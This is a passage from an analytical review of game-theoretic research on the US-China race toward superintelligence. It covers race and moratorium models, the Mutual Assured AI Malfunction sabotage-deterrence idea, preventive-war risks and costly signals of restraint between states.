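Although the model is used to study a moratorium, one state still safely gets superintelligence when both pause. This is closer to careful development than to a ban. A real ban would protect the laggard from a rival's victory and deny the leader a victory it expected, so it could make the laggard more willing to pause and the leader less willing.

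The 15 per cent figure is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. They think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. These show concern, but not that any government fears a catastrophe 1.6 times as much as it wants to win. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

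### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that even a state that greatly fears a disaster may deploy dangerous AI, and that the prospect of a worse disaster won't stop it.

The model covers the last stage of a race, when two rivals are able to deploy. Whoever deploys first pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a value, V, of which the other side gets a share, S. Otherwise both sides suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The expected results are:

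- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- The other side: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys once V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π).

For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and the first state to deploy gets all the benefit. A state will then deploy once the AI is worth 20. If the AI is worth 60 and a disaster costs 100, the first to deploy can expect to lose 30 and the other side 50. Deploying first is better, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If a disaster costs 1,000, the expected losses are 480 and 500, and deploying first is still better by 20.

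Tan calls the range in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With the harm from a disaster set at 100, it covers every AI worth between 20 and 120. A more harmful disaster makes the region larger, because an AI must then be worth more for deployment to break even, while the value at which states start deploying stays the same.

States that trust their own safety work more than their rival's are in an even worse position. Suppose a state thinks its AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance. If a disaster would cost 100, deploying first is worth an extra 10 to the state, enough to offset the whole cost of deployment. It would deploy an AI with no value to stop its rival from deploying first, and a greater fear of disaster would make it deploy sooner. Tan expects that a limited AI accident would not slow such a race unless it led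 governments to change the rewards.

The weak point is the assumption about what a state expects if it waits. In the example, the state accepts a loss of 30 because it expects that if it waits, its rival will deploy and it will lose 50. If it expected its rival to wait too, it would compare a loss of 30 with no loss, and the size of the disaster would again affect its choice.

Tan acknowledges this difference when discussing *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. As Tan describes the study, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. The study's players choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already in it and assume their rival will accelerate. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026)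 adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan also disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether one side can reduce the danger alone. In Tan's basic model, a disaster is equally likely whichever side deploys, so waiting achieves nothing if the rival goes ahead. In the even race that Roussel and colleagues describe, a state that pauses against a racing rival still wins about 18 per cent of the time. Those wins are safe, so pausing reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction matters more than a better chance of winning.

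Tan's assumptions seem to fit the final days of a race better than a race with years left, when each side has time to see whether the other is holding back and to respond. A state that waits to find this out in the final days may lose the race.

### Why it can be dangerous to know how rivals are doing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information about rivals' progress could make a race more dangerous. Governments spend heavily to get this information.

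In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity". For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

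Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and both know that one is ahead by 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it would prefer a roughly 30 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.5, so that its rival could overtake it only by giving up safety altogether. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity were only 0.5, the same lead would allow complete safety.

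In the model, knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, there is no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if everyone knows everything. A team that doesn't know any capabilities gets only a slightly better chance of winning by accepting more danger, while a team that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

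In the model, adding competitors usually raises the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent. This lack of information is still always the safest condition. But when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, it can be safer for every team to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

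These results depend on a race with one decision and a clear finish, in which the team that is slightly ahead is certain to win. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the option of not building the AI. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that nobody knows exactly what it would take to build transformative AI, their name for a breakthrough that changes the contest between states. A leader that doesn't know where the finish is can't cut safety by just enough to win. They also argue that states in a long race need information to keep agreements, because a state can punish cheating only if it can detect it.

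Tan's view falls between the two. Reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rival was far from finishing. But it could also show a laggard that the leader was about to finish, and the laggard might rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring is more likely to help early in a race, when states still have time to punish a broken promise, and more likely to hurt near the end.

### Buying restraint with knowledge

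Tan's remedies include sharing the prize, since a state has less reason to rush if it will benefit from its rival's success. With a disaster cost of 100 in the earlier example, the side that came second would have to receive about 45 per cent of the value for the first side to wait as long as would be best for both. A leader may not agree to give up so much, and a laggard may not believe that the leader will hand over its share. Stafford and Trager look at a deal that starts before anyone has won, in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard agrees not to race.

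The model runs over many rounds. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Each discovery is useful immediately and might also be the breakthrough to transformative AI. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. The first state to reach the breakthrough benefits in every later round, while the loser suffers continuing harm.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery short of the breakthrough, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends and both are free to race. The laggard gets useful technology without doing research, and the leader gets a safe path to the breakthrough. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is testing new technology.

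If the leader offered money instead, the gap would grow while the laggard waited, and the leader could stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader made one large payment at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Cash works in some versions of the model, including a few in which sharing knowledge doesn't, but it tends to fail when discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far away.

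The size of the gap that allows a deal depends largely on how valuable ordinary AI discoveries are. If they are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race. A distant laggard may give up without being offered anything, because research isn't worth its cost. If discoveries are worth somewhat more, a distant laggard would keep racing, but the leader may still share to avoid the accidents the laggard would cause.

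If ordinary discoveries are more valuable still, and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, a deal works only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, a deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard races because it thinks its chance of winning is good enough. With a gap of three or more, the leader doesn't fear the laggard enough to share. When ordinary discoveries are extremely valuable, the two sides race whatever the size of the gap.

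Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing in this example from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would not offer one because it has less to fear from a race and prefers to keep its discoveries. Greater harm from losing gives the leader a reason to offer a deal, but too much makes a laggard close behind refuse it.

Some deals hold even without good monitoring. A laggard that can do research in secret may still choose not to if the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at fixed intervals. But a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing new to share, and because the laggard can't tell this from cheating, the deal could collapse even though the leader was honest.

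Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts offered much less. The superpowers added the promise of technology after other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. This fits the idea that leaders make concessions to rivals who are close enough behind to worry them.

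The comparison has limits. The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, disputes that Washington saw the treaty as a trade of this kind. Some studies also found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. AI may make that problem worse, because general-purpose models serve both civilian and military users. The superpowers were also dealing mostly with weaker countries, some of which relied on them for protection, whereas China would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first and then live with the result. The loss from that result is fixed in the model, but Beijing would have to guess how Washington would behave.

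### How much of a lead is too much?

Models differ on whether a bigger lead is safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with full information, a bigger lead is always safer, until the leader can be completely safe and still win, because a team far behind could overtake only by giving up so much safety that it would probably cause a disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard that races runs the same 15 per cent risk of catastrophe however far behind it is. If the leader is an 88 per cent favourite, a laggard that races while the leader pauses wins about 38 per cent of the time. That makes a large lead dangerous whenever the laggard doesn't fear a catastrophe enough to hold back.

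Stafford and Trager also argue that a leader that is comfortably ahead may have no reason to offer anything in a deal. They count refraining from export controls as a way of sharing technology, so Washington could relax its controls on chip exports to China in return for Chinese restraint. By their argument, though, Washington would have less reason to make that trade if the controls widened its lead over China.

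No one can yet say which case applies to the United States and China. The United States leads by months in public tests, but nobody knows how many of Stafford and Trager's discoveries that represents. In their example, a difference of one discovery is enough to destroy the deal. The two governments could also disagree about the gap. Washington might see no need to share because it thought it was three discoveries ahead, while Beijing thought it was one behind and could still win the race. All these models also leave out the possibility that the laggard attacks the leader's project, which may look most attractive when the laggard can neither win the race nor get a deal.

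## How fear of a rival's lead can end in attack or sabotage

A state that expects to lose the race and can't get a deal may consider attacking the leader's project, even if it doesn't hate the leader. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed how two states can end up at war though both understand the situation perfectly and would be better off at peace.

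### Why a weakening state may fight

Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 100 now and 300 later. If they fight now, the winner takes both amounts, and each side loses 15 from the fighting. Each has an even chance of winning, so war now is worth 185 to each, which is half of 400 minus 15.

One of the two states is about to become weaker. If it waits, its chance of winning will fall to 0.1, and a later war would be worth only 15 to it. Its rival would then have no reason to offer it more than 15 of the later prize. Even if the rival gives up today's whole prize of 100, peace is worth at most 115 to the weakening state. Fighting now is worth more than that, so it attacks.

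An even split at both stages would give each state 200, which both prefer to 185. The rising state could sincerely promise this split, but once it was stronger, it could cut the other state's share of the later prize from 150 to 15, and nobody could make it keep its word. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to reassure because its maker will later have both a reason and the power to break it.

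If the weakening state's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, a later war would be worth 105 to it. Its rival would have to offer at least that much, so peace could be worth 205. The smaller shift in power means that attacking would make no sense, even though the two states are no friendlier. With these numbers, the weakening state prefers war once its later chance drops below one-third. The speed of the shift also matters. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can make a new concession at each step, before the other side has lost much.

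If each side lost more than 100 by fighting, instead of 15, the weakening state could do better by keeping the peace even if its chance of winning fell to 0.1. A nuclear war would surely be that bad, which makes less destructive, less visible attacks more tempting. Suppose the weakening state lost 10 by carrying out a secret operation that slowed its rival's rise, so that its chance of winning fell only to 0.4. It could then get 195, more than from war or waiting, as long as the rival didn't retaliate.

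### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the temptation to sabotage could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

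They start from what a rival has to fear. If one state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, other states are at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including states that never joined the race. The others therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. The rest of the argument rests on three premises:

- Rivals can see a bid for dominance while it is still under way.
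- Rivals can sabotage it at a cost they are willing to bear.
- The leader knows this and therefore doesn't make the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a project in which AI systems take over AI research from humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A commission that advises the US Congress on China has proposed a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would not wait for it to succeed.

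They describe the possible responses as a ladder. It starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and strikes on data centres or power plants to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. They also think the standoff doesn't depend on a treaty, since the great powers are already in it and only have to recognise this.

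Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, points out that mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on preventive sabotage. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked, but under MAIM a government may have to act on a guess about what its rival will build. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another critique, calls MAIM "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction".

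### Spotting a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to create a model and its performance on standard tests. Highly capable models therefore tend to need a lot of computing power, and the data centres that supply it are hard to hide.

AI Frontiers doubts that this is enough to act on, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data also drive progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Monitoring would also have to cover at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing frontier models, some at several sites. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that made its work look less advanced. A state that catches a spy can't easily tell whether the spy was checking on its progress or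 stealing its methods.

AI Frontiers describes two mistakes that could follow. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence. The US government might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. Or the analysts might miss an important new model design and do nothing until China was dominant.

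False alarms could be common even with good intelligence, because most large AI projects are not bids for dominance. Suppose that five projects in 100 are, and that intelligence agencies recognise four of the five but also mistake 10 per cent of the ordinary projects for bids. They would flag four real bids and nine or ten ordinary projects. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong about 70 per cent of the time and would still miss one real bid.

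Waiting for better evidence also becomes riskier as research speeds up. If AI research became ten times faster, a rival could make as much progress in the two months spent confirming a report as it would in 20 months at the old pace. Twenty months is several times the current gap on public tests between the best Chinese open models and the leading American ones. AI Frontiers warns that a government in this position could attack on weak evidence, because missing a real bid would seem worse than acting on a false alarm. If each side expects the other to reason this way, each has a motive to strike first.

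Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states must learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve consumers. They argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day check a site without revealing its secrets. AI Frontiers objects that such inspectors don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

MAIM could work without perfect intelligence, however. A leader might hold back because it can't be sure that its project would stay hidden, which would help deter bids for dominance that analysts might otherwise miss. But this uncertainty would not protect a harmless project that looks dangerous. That seems to be a more serious weakness than missing a hidden bid, since a mistaken attack could start the conflict that MAIM is meant to prevent.

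### Stopping a project without starting a war

Protecting an AI project from a determined state would be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and insiders could betray the project afterwards. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites RAND experts who found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against skilled state attackers.

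Even a state far weaker than the United States can physically attack an American company's data centres. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, so the bombing is poor evidence that a state would start one over AI.

Damaging a project is also easier than ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran kept enriching uranium after that attack. An AI company could also repair the damage and resume work, and sabotage of one American laboratory would leave at least 11 others running. A rival might therefore have to attack repeatedly, risking discovery each time. If the attacks delayed the leader by only a few months, the leader would still end up ahead.

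AI Frontiers argues that sabotage would be easier for China than for the United States, because American companies have lax security and spies can operate more freely in an open society. Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. China's leading companies increasingly publish their models, but a published model reveals little about what a company is training now. If AI Frontiers is right, the threat of sabotage restrains Washington more than Beijing. American officials who believed this would probably try to improve American companies' security before agreeing to hold back.

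### How the leader might respond

Instead of stopping, a leader that fears sabotage could hide its project, divide it among many sites, fortify it, threaten to retaliate, or hurry to finish before anyone can act. To rule out some of these choices, Hendrycks and colleagues draw on a Cold War precedent. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. States could similarly agree not to fortify their largest data centres. They could also build them far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions.

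Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

In Powell's terms, good countermeasures would make falling behind less dangerous. They could keep the weakening state's later chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.1, removing its reason to attack. But if the leader protects its own AI projects well, its rival can no longer count on stopping them. MAIM depends on American projects staying vulnerable, so Washington can't fully adopt both strategies.

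Secrecy also makes sabotage less effective as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also see an advantage in operations that leave few signs. If a project fails and its owner blames bad luck, the owner learns nothing about the threat and will probably try again. If the owner suspects sabotage, it may blame the wrong country. Open sabotage would make the threat clearer, but it would also put the victim under more pressure to retaliate.

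Finally, the leader must believe that stopping would keep it safe. A leader that expected sabotage whatever it did would have nothing to gain by holding back, so a strategy built on threats also needs some reassurance. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will use the time to agree on better ways to check on each other. MAIM gives good reasons to think that a race could provoke sabotage, but weaker reasons to think that the fear of sabotage would stop the race.

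### How likely is a preventive war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war, and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They also found that a state seemed more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, MAIM puts too much weight on attacks against a leader that is still building its system, and the greater danger would come afterwards, from the leader itself. Powell's model suggests why. A state that alone has AGI will lose its advantage when others catch up, which gives it a reason to attack while it is ahead. It might also expect its AI to make a war easier to win. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly would have to fight without AGI, and decide whether to attack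 before anyone knows what AGI can do.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is. The early nuclear age offers some support for the second possibility. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount. Neither attack happened. Two cases can't settle the question, and they also show that serious people consider such attacks.

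*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses what the United States should do if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, wrote that Washington should then consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres before the system was complete. He acknowledged that this could lead to military escalation.

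*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a reply in the state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that both countries have nuclear weapons. It pointed to the think tank's ties to former officials and suggested that the think tank's ideas might become policy.

This exchange bears on MAIM, which requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack. When an American expert discussed such attacks in public, Chinese newspapers treated the discussion as proof of hostility. Beijing may be more cautious in private. But the reaction fits the security dilemma better than stable deterrence, because a measure that some Americans see as a last resort in an extreme case gave Chinese readers a new reason to fear the United States.

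Since nobody has yet fought a war over AI, researchers also use games to study how one might start. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) describes its game Breakwater, in which the United States and China race to AGI and one side might attack the other's AI industry with military force, cyberattacks or other means. RAND wants to learn under what conditions competitors take such steps, how their beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks they accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

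RAND presents its lessons from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. These can help researchers choose which conditions to study further, but they can't show how often real governments would attack. Even a long series of games would leave that uncertain, because players who choose war don't have to live through it.

### Would faster development be safer?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that if uncertainty makes rivals dangerous, it might help to get through the uncertain period quickly. She thinks the main danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what would make them attack. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.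 She expects it to be long, because she puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

Kreps wants development to be visible as well as fast. Developers could publish test results and disclose roughly how much computing power they use without giving away their designs. AGI might then help governments foresee how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade. She concedes that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secret could end up at a disadvantage, and that a flawed system could mislead governments that trusted it too much.

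Brundage takes nearly the opposite view in the same collection, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He also thinks much less time remains than Kreps does, and predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, there is no long uncertain period to shorten, and going faster would mostly cause more accidents.

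Kreps's proposal addresses wars that begin with a misunderstanding. In Powell's example, the weakening state attacks because it knows exactly how weak it will become, so better information would not change its mind. A faster race could make the problem worse, because power would shift further before the leader had time to offer concessions. But the weakening state would also have less time to prepare an attack.

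Openness would therefore help most when a country's lead is less alarming than its rival fears. If China could see that the American lead was only a few months and not growing, it would have less reason to resort to attack or sabotage. But if it saw that the United States was about to pull far ahead, it would need some other reason to believe that Washington would not use the advantage against it.

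## Four ways to make a peaceful intention believable

Beijing would learn little from a promise by Washington never to use powerful AI to attack or dominate China, even if the promise were true. A government that was planning an attack would probably say the same, because it would give up nothing by doing so and might stop China from preparing. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk.

AI companies have the same difficulty with their published principles. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that an ethical statement works as a signal to outsiders only if the companies that make it reliably behave better than those that don't.

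### What a signal has to cost

In signalling models, the sender has a hidden "type", here restrained or aggressive, which the rival tries to infer from what the sender does. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how a restrained state can reassure a rival more convincingly than by talk alone. It makes a gesture that an aggressive state would lose too much by copying.

Suppose that being trusted is worth 30 to a restrained state, which wants years of trade and lower military spending. It is worth only 20 to an aggressive state, which would lose those benefits once it attacked. If a gesture costs 25, the restrained state gains 5 by making it and the aggressive state would lose 5. Only the restrained state makes the gesture, so a rival that knows these numbers can conclude that a state making it is restrained. Any cost between 20 and 30 separates the two types. At a cost of 15 both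 types would make the gesture, and at 35 neither would. When both types act alike, which is called pooling, the rival can't tell them apart.

A gesture can also distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one because the aggressive state would lose more by making it. Suppose the gesture is to scrap long-range bombers, and being trusted is worth 30 to either state. A restrained state might lose 10 in security, so it would scrap them. An aggressive state might lose 40, because it needed the bombers for its attack, so it would keep them. A rival can therefore learn more from what a state gives up than from how much it spends.

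A sacrifice cannot make a peaceful intention believable if an aggressor values trust more than a restrained state does and both would lose the same amount by making the sacrifice. An aggressor that could conquer a trusting rival might value trust at 50, and it would then make any sacrifice that a restrained state would make. A decisive lead could create this problem by greatly increasing what an aggressor could gain from deception.

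Real governments don't know the numbers, but an imperfect signal can still change their minds. Suppose 80 per cent of restrained governments would make a certain gesture and only 20 per cent of aggressive ones would. A rival that initially thought restraint and aggression equally likely should raise its estimate of the chance of restraint from 50 to 80 per cent if it sees the gesture, and lower it from 50 to 20 per cent if the gesture never comes. A peaceful government that skips an expected gesture because of a budget fight at home may therefore look aggressive.

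Competition limits how much a sender can sacrifice to be believed. Rosenstock notes that developers can send signals that require little of them without changing what they do, while more demanding ones may be incompatible with commercial success. States in an AI race have a similar problem. A six-month pause might convince a rival, but a government four months ahead would lose its lead by pausing that long.

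### Four kinds of cost

Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more by classifying costs according to when the state incurs them and whether their size depends on what it does next.

| | The state pays whatever it does next | The amount depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
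| It pays later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner looked for AI examples of all four in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET. Some of their examples have held up better than others, and some were never good illustrations of restraint.

A state ties its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word. If a president publicly promises never to use nuclear weapons first, keeping the promise carries no penalty, but breaking it would provoke anger at home and abroad. The AI examples in *Decoding Intentions* include government policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models.

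American statements about caution in military AI are harder to believe now than they were in 2023. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, thinks it must have the most capable AI "without guardrails", according to the Center for a New American Security (2026). *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American policy group ARI, describes the department as moving aggressively to put AI into service. A foreign government would see little sign that American leaders fear the consequences of departing from their earlier statements, although this doesn't prove that Washington has broken a particular promise.

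A sunk cost is one that a state cannot recover once it has paid it. The usual military example is mobilising troops, but this is not a pure sunk cost because it also improves the state's chances in a war. Fearon thought pure examples were rare. A peaceful example would be a state building laboratories and housing for foreign inspectors at its missile bases. It would not get the money back if it later threw the inspectors out.

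For AI, *Decoding Intentions* suggests large test facilities and rules that make developers license or register their algorithms. A test facility is expensive, but an army also tests the AI it plans to fight with, so an aggressor would willingly pay for one too. Licensing rules fit the category less well because companies bear much of the cost and a later government can repeal the rules.

A state pays instalment costs over time. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, which the United States must guard and maintain for years after building it. He estimates that a NATO base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain. Such a base signals a willingness to fight for an ally, but a state could signal restraint in the same way by paying each year for inspections of its own forces.

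In AI, the instalments would be continuing checks on AI systems and records of how data centres use their chips. These still look like the most promising signals of restraint, if the technology works well enough. A state would have to keep allowing the checks and sharing the records for as long as it wanted its rival to believe it, and the rival would notice if it stopped. But a government can cancel future instalments, so Quek suggests that a state may also have to tie its hands, for instance by publicly promising to continue them. Some instalments need no such support because stopping would hurt the state more than continuing.

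With reducible costs, the state pays now and recovers some of the money later by keeping its word. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters. The shelters would have made a war less terrible for American civilians, though they would hardly have helped American soldiers win a battle. This made Kennedy's threat to fight easier to believe. To signal a peaceful intention, a state could convert a missile factory to make tractors, which would repay the expense only if the factory kept making them for years.

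*Decoding Intentions* suggests investing in more interpretable AI, systems whose workings people can better understand. The investment may pay for itself through fewer failures. But an aggressive army would also benefit from weapons that fail less often, so the investment would show restraint only if the state had to stay peaceful to get its money back. A more direct way to do this would be a deposit that a neutral bank held and returned only if the state kept its promise.

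Most real signals work in several of these ways at once. When Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he publicly staked his reputation on it and committed the navy to what he warned could be months of effort. He also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which would have reduced the loss of life in a war. Just before Khrushchev wrote to propose a peaceful settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties.

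Signals can also contradict each other. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends that governments and companies match their messages, but warns that companies may think about the costs differently. If Washington promised to hold back while American developers advertised their plans for superintelligence, Beijing would have to decide which to believe. The full report adds that a signal can offend people it was not meant for. American support for "democratic AI", which respects human rights and privacy, may alienate partners that don't share those principles and invite charges of hypocrisy.

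### Small gestures may be wasted

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. All participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

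| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could earn it back. For the other three kinds, ratings were slightly lower at a low cost than at no cost, but the differences could have been chance. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of will. A high cost clearly helped for sunk costs, tied hands and reducible costs. For instalments, the difference between a high cost and no cost could also have been chance. People may give less weight to what a state has yet to pay.

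These ratings are a poor guide to which mechanism works best. When the cost was zero, X had nothing at stake in any of the four experiments, so the ratings should have been about the same, but they ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have changed people's answers by more than any signal did except the costly reducible one. Comparisons within a row are safer because the wording hardly changed.

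All four experiments also concerned a threat to start a war, and nobody has shown that people judge promises of peace in the same way. If they do, a government that makes several small concessions on AI may get no credit for them and would do better to make one large one.

### Showing restraint instead of resolve

Most research on costly signals is about resolve, or the willingness to fight. One article from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, applies sinking costs and tying hands to American efforts to deter China from attacking a partner. Signalling restraint is different, and steps that help with one can hurt the other. For example, a state that moves troops to a border makes its threats more believable and its peaceful assurances less so.

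A threat is also easier to judge by results than a promise of restraint. If the rival crosses the line, everyone can see whether the state carries out its threat. A state that promises restraint has to keep its word every day, even when it would gain most by breaking it. Ten years of restraint therefore don't show whether the state is peaceful or is aggressive and waiting for a better chance.

A threat needs a promise of restraint to work. The economist Thomas Schelling noted that "One more step and I shoot" stops people only if they believe they will be safe if they stop. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) applies this to Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands if he expected Washington to overthrow him anyway. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, an article in *International Security*, likewise argues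 that severe and believable threats can fail when the target doubts the promise that goes with them. Threats to sabotage AI projects can fail for the same reason.

Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's peaceful intentions harder to believe. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, so others believe its threats more readily. For the same reason, they expect it to make new demands after they give in. A strong state therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its agreements and not asking for more.

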